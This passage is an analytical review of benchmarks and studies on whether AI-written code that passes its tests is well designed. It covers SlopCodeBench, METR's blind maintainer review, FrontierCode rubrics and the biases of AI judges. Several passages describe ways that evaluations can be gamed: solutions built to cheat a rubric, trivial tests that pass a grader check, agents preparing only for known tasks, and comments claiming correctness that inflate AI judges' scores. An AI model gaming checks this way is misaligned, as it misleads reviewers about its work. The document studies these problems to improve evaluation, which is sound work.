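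The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but this doesn't show that erosion made the code harder to extend, since the programs were also larger by then and the requests may have been harder. An experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, who told agents to avoid a list of wasteful habits, is a better test. For GPT-5.5, the instruction cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. If these scores measured what makes code hard to extend, the agent should have passed more checkpoints, but it passed fewer (9.2% instead of 14.8%, or 24.0% instead of 28.1% counting only new tests). Two other models showed small changes in either direction. The instruction may have distracted the models from getting the code to work, and eight requests may be too few for cleaner code to help. So far, though, the benchmark provides no evidence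 that improving its quality scores makes later changes easier.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, take the future changes from real projects. Each of their 100 tasks starts with a project's code at one date and aims for the behaviour it had at a later date, on average 233 days and 71 commits afterwards. One agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. Another agent edits the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The score after round i, written a_i, is the share of the missing tests that now pass, and it turns negative if the code passes fewer tests than it did at the start. The overall score gives later rounds more weight:

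$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i}, \qquad \gamma \geq 1$$

Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both get 0.60. With γ = 2, the first still gets 0.60 and the second gets 0.77.

Chen and colleagues reason that an agent which writes poorly organised code early will struggle later, so a score weighted towards later rounds reflects maintainability. But the agents start from human code and work towards a fixed target. They usually get the easy tests to pass first, so progress would slow even if their code were well designed. The score probably measures an agent's skill at maintenance more than the design of the code it wrote.

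The benchmark's results on regressions, where an edit breaks a test that used to pass, are easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than 25% of the time, and only two Claude Opus models did so more than half the time. Newer models from the same company always had higher overall scores than older ones, so these figures will soon be out of date.

### How long merged code lasts

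Benchmarks have to invent later changes or replay them from a project's history, but researchers can also track what happens to code that real projects have accepted. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but changes to fix problems were 46% more frequent for agent code. Across projects, the overall burden of maintaining agent code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of changes merged without review.

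*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the method. It analyses 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 88 ways. Each analysis gives a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio of 0.8 means that an agent line is 20% less likely to change than a human line.

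For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, 42 of the 44 ratios were below 1, so their code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the analysis. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, it did so in only 3. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and later commits changed few of them, so Devin's code looked longer-lasting when every line counted equally than when every pull request did. *Will It Survive?* (2026), the group's earlier study, weighted pull requests equally for its main result.

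The finding about fixes is also uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's study design to their own data, agent code had 32% fewer fixes if they classified commits using keyword rules first, and 37% more if they used language models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

How long code survives would be a poor measure of its design, even if survival could be measured perfectly. A line may last because it is well written, because nobody uses that feature, or because nobody dares to touch it. Survival also would not distinguish the two payment programs. Adding gift cards means writing new lines in one place in one program and in five places in the other, but the old lines for cards and transfers can stay unchanged in both.

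### Follow-on tasks as an oversight signal

Developers could test AI-written code this way before accepting it. They would ask for two designs, have agents make the same likely changes to each, and keep the design that was easier to change. Unlike a coupling metric, this test would detect the problem with the scattered payment program, but only if someone thought to include a new payment type among the changes.

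The choice of changes can decide the result. Suppose a new payment type takes 1 hour to add in the central version and 5 in the scattered one, while a new rule for recording refunds takes 2 hours in the central version and 1 in the scattered one. If a fraction p of future changes are new payment types and the rest are refund rules, the average hours per change are:

$$\text{central: } p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p \qquad \text{scattered: } 5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$$

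The central version takes less work to change if p is above 0.2. The scattered version would score better on a test of only refund rules, but it would be the wrong choice for a shop that adds a payment type every few months.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote their own changes and discarded problems that did not test design decisions, so their benchmark probably makes design look more important than it is in everyday work. Changes from a project's history are more realistic, but they leave out any that developers avoided because the existing design made them too difficult. A team could draw changes from both the project's history and its product plans, and weight each kind of change by how likely it is. The team should also hide the chosen changes from the agent that writes the code, which could otherwise prepare only for those.

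Agents make the test much faster and cheaper. Years passed before Simula's systems were changed, and the maintenance project cost €50,000 for 12 pieces of work. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 averaged six minutes and $1.51 per checkpoint. Agents therefore remove the wait for the programming, but nobody can speed up finding out which changes users will want.

Noise is a bigger obstacle when judging a single pull request. If agents succeed 51% of the time on one design and 46% on another, about the average gap in CodeThread, a project would need roughly 1,500 independent attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With success rates of 80% and 50%, about 40 attempts on each would be enough. Follow-on tasks are therefore better suited to comparing AI models over many outputs, or to catching serious design mistakes, than to choosing between two decent designs. Recording the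 time taken and the number of files edited might help, because a pass shows only that the agent got the change to work, possibly by adding yet another list of payment types.

It is also unclear whether code that is easy for agents to change is easy for people. CodeThread, SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI all used agents to make the changes, and Patel and colleagues say that recruiting enough developers for their tasks was not feasible. But in the projects Rahman and colleagues studied, people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. Simula's developers complained about misleading names and having to search through many nearly empty classes, problems that might hinder an agent much less. Developers could repeat a small sample of the agents' changes to see whether they find the same design easier. If they don't, whoever runs the project has to decide whether people or agents will maintain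 the code.

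## What reviewers find in AI code that passes its tests

A maintainer has to accept or reject a pull request long before anyone knows how hard the code will be to change. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an experiment comparing maintainers' decisions with test results on the same AI-written code.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

The code came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Its automated grader runs tests on an AI agent's change and counts the issue as resolved if they all pass. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the issues, and 265 of the changes had passed the grader's tests.

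The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They reviewed it on GitHub much as they normally would, except that they had no automated checks and were told to ignore whether the change included tests. Ignoring tests helped the agents, whose instructions had not asked for proper ones. The maintainers then said whether they would merge the change, gave their main reason if not, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

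The researchers also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The researchers counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection, which seems reasonable because when maintainers looked at failing changes for 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue.

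On average, the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them:

| Average over the five models | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Change passed the tests | about 58% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted | about 33% |
| Maintainers would merge it, unadjusted | about 23% |

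So maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests (23/58), compared with 68% of the human ones.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, not 50%. The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. The study's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

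### What the 68% measures

The 68% reflects several factors, not just how often maintainers agree with each other. A maintainer might reject a once-merged change because reviewers are inconsistent, because the project's standards have risen since, or because there were no automated checks to settle a doubt. Some maintainers may also have recognised a change that their project had merged, which would raise the figure.

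Nor can anyone turn it into a kappa, because all 47 changes had the same earlier verdict. Suppose two maintainers each accept a share p of all pull requests, and one of them accepts 68% of those the other accepted. Then:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.68 - p}{1 - p}$$

Kappa is 0.54, which is moderate agreement, if p is 0.30, but it is 0 if p is 0.68, because the maintainer then accepts the same share of everything. The experiment doesn't reveal p.

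The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so at least half of the human changes they rejected were near misses. Many of the AI changes fell further short. Even when the researchers counted any change that reached 80% as a pass, the models' scores were only about half of their automated scores.

### Bugs, formatting and design

Some of the gap comes from functional errors rather than poor design. Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't correctly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). METR charts the split but gives no percentages. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for functional errors. An engineer interviewed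 in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) said that few were for breaking other code.

The 24.2 points therefore include bugs that the tests missed, and better tests could catch some of those. But a change that was both broken and badly designed may be counted only as a functional error, so the chart could understate how often maintainers disliked a design. The quality category also covers formatting, which is much easier to fix than a poor division of the code.

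The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also drew more complaints about functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller experiment but gives a more detailed breakdown, though METR's own staff did the reviewing. They judged none of 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet mergeable, including the four that had passed the human-written tests. All four came with inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. Two had other quality problems, a category that included brittle and hard-to-maintain code, and one had a functional error. The reviewers estimated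 that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, on tasks that had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. Most of these faults were in things a project can check for or ask for explicitly.

### Newer models and real review queues

In the 2026 experiment, maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that quality is lagging behind test performance, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the trend line is based on only five models. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

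The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since surpassed. Each agent got only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from maintainers' own projects, where reviews aren't blinded. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI is involved in about 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library. Over the past year, these pull requests went from wrong or superficial to "in the right ballpark". Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, is less positive about Apache DataFusion, which had 500 open pull requests by mid-October. Lamb still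 sees a lot of AI code that works but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom rather than the cause. The two projects may attract different contributors, and Lamb thinks most of DataFusion's new pull requests came from short prompts with little human review.

Merge decisions in such projects are hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers left no comment when closing most of the pull requests they had marked as slop, and closed a few solely because they looked AI-written. Acceptance is not clear evidence of quality either. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the AI refactorings, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a static analyser.

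Knowing that an AI wrote the code also affects reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. They were less willing if the change came from an AI. The drop was largest for refactorings, which are meant to improve the design without changing behaviour, and it was no smaller among experienced reviewers. This caution may be sensible, but it means that a comparison of human and AI designs needs blind review.

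### Turning a design rule into a test

Blind review by maintainers is too slow to apply to every change. If a project can state what it requires of a design, a program may be able to check whether the code meets those requirements. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 21 small C++ programs built for the purpose. Each comes with a change request, hidden tests of behaviour, and a hidden structural probe, a script that inspects how the code is organised.

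In one case, a program calls a function named add, which adds two numbers. Over three requests, the agent has to make the function work for four number types: first int, then float and double, then long long. It could write four nearly identical definitions, one per type, or a single template, in which a placeholder stands for the type and the compiler fills it in. Both versions give the same answers and pass the same tests.

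The probe checks for a generic definition, such as a template, and fails the code if it finds more than one definition tied to a particular type. The reasoning is the same as for the payment program. A fifth type would need another definition in the repetitive version but no edit in the generic one. The researchers tested 23 combinations of model and setup, and 17 produced the repetitive version.

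Developers could disagree about how bad that version is. Adding a type to the explicit list takes one line. The template would also accept two pieces of text and join them, so a developer who wanted only numbers might prefer the list. The probe assumes that more types will come, although the sequence of requests gives the agent some reason to expect them.

With 21 cases and 23 setups, there were 483 results:

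| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the probe | 175 | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the probe | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests only | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 8.7% |

Of the 239 solutions that worked, 64 (27%) had the structural fault the probe tested for. This is the more relevant figure for a reviewer who sees only code that has passed its tests. But 48 of the 64 came from three cases, including the add function, so the figure depends heavily on whether those three probes are fair.

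The best setups, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, passed 12 of the 21 cases. On average, the setups passed 53.5% of single-request cases and 20.6% of cases with several requests, where each change builds on the last. The pass rate was lowest for controlling dependencies, which is close to what this literature calls coupling, where 2 of 46 attempts passed. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign that models struggle with architecture, but at most 16 of the 44 failed attempts can have been working code with a bad structure, because the three cases that produced most of the purely structural failures concern other topics. The rest failed the tests or didn't compile. Failures of that kind were probably much more common than in ordinary use, because the agents could read files but not run anything.

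*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) similarly combines behavioural tests with automatic checks of structure, on 100 tasks that involve writing the server side of web applications. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark adds grading criteria written by maintainers.

### Rules taken from old code reviews

Zhu and colleagues wrote their own rules, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, looked for rules that six real projects already enforce. They used a language model to extract each suggestion and its reason from past review discussions, six comments at a time. The model then compared the code before and after the discussion to check whether the code's author had adopted the suggestion. The researchers grouped similar suggestions into constraints, each with one or more acceptable options and the conditions under which they apply. After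 human checking, they had 1,787 constraints linked to 495 issues.

One constraint from Django, a framework for building websites, is that a file-locking function should catch only the error that means another process holds the lock. An AI agent's version caught every operating-system error, which could hide an unrelated failure.

Since no test can settle whether a change respects such a constraint, three language models vote on whether the change satisfies it, violates it or falls outside it. On a sample of 318 changes, their verdicts matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time. (The reported kappa of 0.79 looks too high. With three possible verdicts, 80.8% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.7 at most, unless the two figures count different things.)

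The table shows results for some of the agents. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark than Verified, with larger changes.

| Agent's model | Benchmark | Passed tests | Met every applicable constraint | Violated at least one | None applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | Verified | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
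| Kimi-K2 | Pro | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |

The figures for meeting every constraint are low partly because they include changes to which no constraint applied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all the applicable constraints in 52% of the remaining changes on Verified and 57% on Pro. The figures are also lower because a change that misses even one constraint doesn't count.

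Whether a change passed its tests had almost no association with whether it met the constraints. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.12. Errors by the AI judges would lower this figure, but probably not by enough to hide a strong association.

Yu and colleagues then gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their changes. The share of changes with a violation fell only from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Pro, and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that missing information was not the only cause. All but one of the models also passed fewer tests after revising. Some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judges, but in one example the agent recognised that it should reuse existing code and still fell back on its own version in some cases.

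Many of these constraints cover more than design quality. The researchers' leading example is a bug. A Django change removed duplicate database results in a way that passed every test but failed on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The violation rates are best read as how often a change would have met a known objection from reviewers, whatever the objection was about.

Both studies also lack rates for human developers. Yu and colleagues mention that some changes the projects' own developers approved did not fully meet the constraints, but they don't say how many. In the blind review, maintainers rejected 32% of human work that had previously been merged, so it would be unwise to assume that people would score close to 100% in these studies.

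### What the checks miss

Constraints taken from reviews cover only what somebody once objected to. If every regular contributor follows a convention without comment, it doesn't appear in the review discussions, and an AI agent new to the project may be the first to break it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss such tacit decisions. Lamb's complaint about code that solves a problem nobody has would be even harder to write as a rule, because it depends on what users want.

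Rules can also conflict. Suppose a project has one rule against repeating logic and another against adding dependencies between files. The scattered payment program repeats logic, and the central one adds dependencies. Because a single violation fails a change, both programs would fail, and the measure wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The constraints do record when each option applies, which helps if reviewers have discussed the same conflict before. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by building each case around one main rule, but a maintainer usually must weigh several at once.

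A check that relies on existing tests has the same gaps as the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a clean-up step that looks for unnecessary edits by undoing an agent's edits one at a time and rerunning the tests the agent used. In the payment program, if no test covered gift-card refunds, this step would treat the code for them as unnecessary. The step also needs a usable test command and more than one piece of code to try removing, and only 1,027 of the 6,724 changes had both.

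Finally, a probe can reject a good design that its author didn't think of. One case in *Needle in the Repo* asks for a narrower interface to a sorting step, and the probe searches the code for names that fit the program's existing pattern, such as SortView. Zhu and colleagues say this checks whether the agent followed the program's structure and doesn't enforce a naming preference. They tried each probe on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses before using it, but they chose those examples themselves, so a sound design with an unexpected name could still fail.

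In the case that asks agents to restructure and reuse existing code, none of the 23 setups passed the probe, although 16 produced working code. Either all 16 designs were poor or the probe was too narrow. Developers who didn't help write the probe could settle this by comparing the 16 solutions with the intended one, without knowing which was which.

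## Rubrics and AI judges of code quality

A script that searches for expected names can reject a good design that uses different ones. A language model can instead read the code and decide whether it meets a requirement written in ordinary English. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, grades behaviour with tests, and style and design with language models. Software maintainers write the requirements for each task as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

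### How FrontierCode grades a change

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the version that Cognition launched in June 2026, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. That is more than 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person. This much work is practical for a benchmark, because any number of models can attempt the same task, but no project could write a rubric this carefully for every pull request.

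An AI agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Its change then goes through several kinds of check:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Run the maintainer's tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names and wording |
| Does it break anything or violate formatting rules? | Run the project's own build and style commands |
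| Do the agent's tests capture the problem? | Run them on the original code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limit which files and how many lines may change. Sometimes a language model also checks where the edits fall |
| Is the code readable, well designed and consistent with the project? | A language model reviews the change against written instructions |

Some of these checks are easier to satisfy than they look. If a task asks for a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the original code, where the function doesn't exist yet. A test that calls the function and checks nothing else could therefore pass this part of the grading.

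The limits on scope can also conflict with good design. Suppose the task is to add gift cards to the scattered payment program. Moving all the payment types into a sixth file would make the next addition easier, but it would change more code than the task needs. The maintainer has to decide in advance whether to allow that.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a change must meet to be acceptable, or a non-blocker, which only affects the score. Suppose a rubric has two blockers worth 30 points each and four non-blockers worth 10 each. A change that meets both blockers and one non-blocker scores 70. A change that misses one blocker but meets every other criterion scores 0, even though its points also add up to 70.

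### Two patches that print the same warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for diagnostic messages. Some warnings take up several lines, and there are two obvious ways to print them. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted this:

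```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

std::cerr is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. They differ only if someone later changes LOG_WARNING, for example to write warnings to a file. The maintainer's version would then send the whole message to the file, while the model's version would send only the first line there and leave the rest on the screen. Every multi-line warning written the model's way depends on a detail that the new function was supposed to hide. The rubric makes this a blocker, so the model's patch scores 0.

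There is a good case for the criterion. The task said to use the function for every warning, and the later lines are part of the warning. But the task also said that warnings must always go to standard error, so the model's assumption holds as long as that requirement does. If a maintainer had made the criterion a non-blocker worth 10 points, a patch that failed only this criterion would score 90. Much of the verdict therefore depends on how likely the maintainer thinks LOG_WARNING is to change, and how much work it would then take to fix the leftover lines.

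### Attempts to cheat the rubric

Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to break the rubric in two ways. The author first looks for a wrong or incomplete solution that still passes, as a lazy or dishonest programmer would. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, searches for further ways to cheat. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the intended one and checks that it passes. This second check matters most for design because it directly tests for the problem with the SortView probe.

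The author then writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If one they consider mediocre gets 95%, they change the criteria or weights. More experienced contributors and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

This process should catch vague criteria and obvious loopholes. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the same person writes the rubric and scores the four solutions. Someone who cares too much about short functions will build that preference into both the rubric and the scores. Reviewers could notice, but finding a rubric sensible is different from grading the solutions independently and arriving at the same order.

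Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any pull request that met these standards. A direct test would have maintainers review a mix of passing and failing AI changes without seeing the rubric, as METR did with changes that had passed their tests. The launch post reports no such trial and gives no score for human developers.

### Cognition's accuracy claim

Cognition sells Devin and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in what its FrontierCode benchmark rewards. Cognition also states its main accuracy claim inconsistently. In the launch post's summary, FrontierCode's rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, including good solutions that fail, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks".

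These claims can differ a lot. If another benchmark misjudges 20 solutions, 10 in each direction, removing 81% of the false positives would leave about 12 errors, while removing 81% of all errors would leave about 4. Both figures also depend on someone's decision about which solutions were really good. That decision is fairly straightforward for a bug, but for the LOG_WARNING patch it means siding with the maintainer.

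Outsiders can't easily check, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. The research group Epoch AI grades benchmarks as verified or flawed if it has enough information, as Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It labels a later revision "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

### Scores in June and October 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These averages imply scores of roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The estimates are approximate because Cognition reports each score at the model's best reasoning setting, which could differ between sets. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. If Cognition chose the hardest tasks by how badly models did on them, these scores are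 low partly because of that selection.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, introduced a harder version and compared eight models on it and on version 1.1:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
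| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The lower scores don't necessarily mean the models design code worse than version 1.1 suggested. The new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and they have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers lower scores even if each is no harder to meet than the old ones. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker would meet all of them in 70% of attempts with 7 blockers and 60% with 10.

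Many of the added requirements also concern correctness. Cognition wanted to test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a similar place. An agent that updated only four of the five payment files would fail a criterion like that. This is useful to know, but it means a low score may reflect an overlooked bug rather than a poor design.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2, the company's own model, came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 (50.0% against 50.9%) but scored far lower on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% against 55.8%). In the October comparison, SWE-2 ranked third on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, where its score was 26.1 points lower. The drop probably wasn't caused by Cognition tuning the model to its own benchmark, because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell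 by almost the same amount (26.5 points). Cognition's training added about 6 points on both versions.

The new version also raises doubts about what "mergeable" means. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the original benchmark. Some may differ because the task combines several pull requests, but Cognition says its audits often found overlooked edge cases in solutions taken from the projects. The rubrics are therefore probably stricter than maintainers were when they merged the original code. That is a reasonable way to set a high standard, but it means a failing score doesn't show that a maintainer would have rejected the change.

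### A rubric written by one maintainer

Suppose two maintainers of the payment program write rubrics for it. The first rubric requires, as a blocker, that payment types appear in only one file. The second requires, also as a blocker, that a reader can follow a refund from start to finish in one file. The scattered version scores 0 on the first rubric, and the central version scores 0 on the second. Even if an AI judge applied both rubrics perfectly, the maintainers would still disagree about which version to accept.

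How much a rubric helps depends on why experts disagree. Suppose two reviewers' ratings of the same code have a correlation of 0.4. If they disagree because they are rushed or overlook things, writing the criteria down and checking each one should bring their ratings closer together. If they disagree because they have different standards, scores from a rubric that perfectly captures one reviewer's standard will still have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the other's ratings.

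A benchmark could test whether one maintainer's rubric represents the project's standard by having two maintainers of the same project write rubrics for a task separately, then grading the same set of changes with both. If the two rubrics ranked the changes in nearly the same order, either one would represent the standard well. The maintainers in METR's experiment rejected 32% of human-written changes that their own projects had once merged, which is some reason to expect less agreement.

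Rubrics make disagreements easier to discuss. A developer can object that the LOG_WARNING criterion shouldn't be a blocker, but a design score of 2 out of 4 gives them little specific to dispute. Anyone with the results for each criterion can also recalculate the score with different weights. A project could report that a patch scores between 0 and 90 depending on which maintainer sets the weights, which would be more informative than reporting the average of 45.

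### How often AI judges agree with people

A rubric with sound criteria still needs a judge that applies them correctly. CoReEval, a benchmark that compares language models' readability scores with human ratings, found correlations of 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Noise in the human ratings could partly explain the low Java correlation. If each rating came from one person and had a reliability of 0.4, dividing by the square root of the reliability (0.63) would raise the correlation to about 0.40. The correction would be smaller if the ratings were averaged across several people. The same division would raise the Python correlation only to 0.03, so noise can't plausibly explain that result.

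Agreement can also look high when the judge adds almost nothing. In a comparison of AI and human verdicts on refactorings, raw agreement was 77.7% but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.047. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_{\text{chance}} = \frac{0.777 - 0.047}{1 - 0.047} \approx 0.766$$

Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement on 76.6% of the refactorings. This would happen if, for example, people and the AI judge each approved about 86% of them. People would then reject about 14 of every 100 refactorings, and the judge would reject only two or three of those 14. A team that used the judge to screen for bad refactorings would miss most of them, despite the 77.7% agreement rate.

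Other results are more favourable. The AI judges that Yu and colleagues used to check constraints from past code reviews matched human experts about 81% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The human figure provides a baseline for the judge, but the study tested general chatbot answers, not software design.

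These results may differ largely because the judges were asked different kinds of question. Yu and colleagues asked about one stated requirement at a time, whereas a judge giving a readability score has to decide what matters and how much. Similarly, Mäntylä's students agreed closely on whether a method had too many parameters but much less on whether someone should refactor it. An AI judge is therefore probably more reliable at checking whether every line of a warning goes through LOG_WARNING than at scoring the design of a whole patch. The main advantage of a rubric is that it breaks a broad judgment into narrow questions, although someone still has to choose the right ones.

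Errors can still add up when an AI judge answers narrow questions. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a good change on 3% of criteria. If a rubric has five blockers that depend on the judge, and its errors are independent, about 14% of good changes will score 0. A project could reduce this by having a person check every failure that rests only on the AI judge.

None of these comparisons tests whether AI judges can tell how well someone has divided up a large program. A fair test would show the judge and several maintainers the same pairs of designs, with the rest of the project available to all of them. It would then compare the judge's rate of agreement with maintainers to the maintainers' rate of agreement with each other. If maintainers agree with each other on 70% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them on 68% is doing about as well as another maintainer would, but 68% would be poor if maintainers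 agreed on 95%.

### Names, comments and length

An AI judge may also be influenced by features unrelated to the code's quality. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues had language models score programs that did the same thing but differed in superficial ways, such as variable names and comments. Some comments said that the code was correct, and others said that an expert had written it. These differences affected every model they tested and could raise or lower scores. Asking the models to write test cases before scoring didn't solve the problem.

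In that study, the models judged correctness, so changing variable names should not have affected their judgments. When a model judges design, whether a name change should matter depends on the change. Renaming refundAmount to x makes the code harder to read, so a judge of readability should lower its score, but renaming it to amountToRefund should have almost no effect. Anyone testing an AI judge of design therefore has to use changes that experts agree are irrelevant, or they will mistake good judgment for bias.

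Adding a claim in a comment is a cleaner test because it gives no information about how the program is organised. A team could take 50 changes that the judge has already scored, add a comment to each saying that a senior engineer approved the design, and score them again. Any systematic rise in the scores would be an error. AI agents often write comments and summaries along with their code, so a judge whose scores rise in response to such claims would be easy to mislead, even by accident.

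Length can also sway a judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained lists and lengthened them by adding a reworded copy of the same list. Two of the three models tested rated the padded answer higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. All three models are now very old, and newer ones may do better. In code, a bias toward length could reward repetition and unnecessary explanation. But a judge that had learned to favour short code could reward a function for leaving out error handling. Comparing designs of similar length avoids both problems, though it also hides any real benefit of a shorter design.

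### Models that judge their own work

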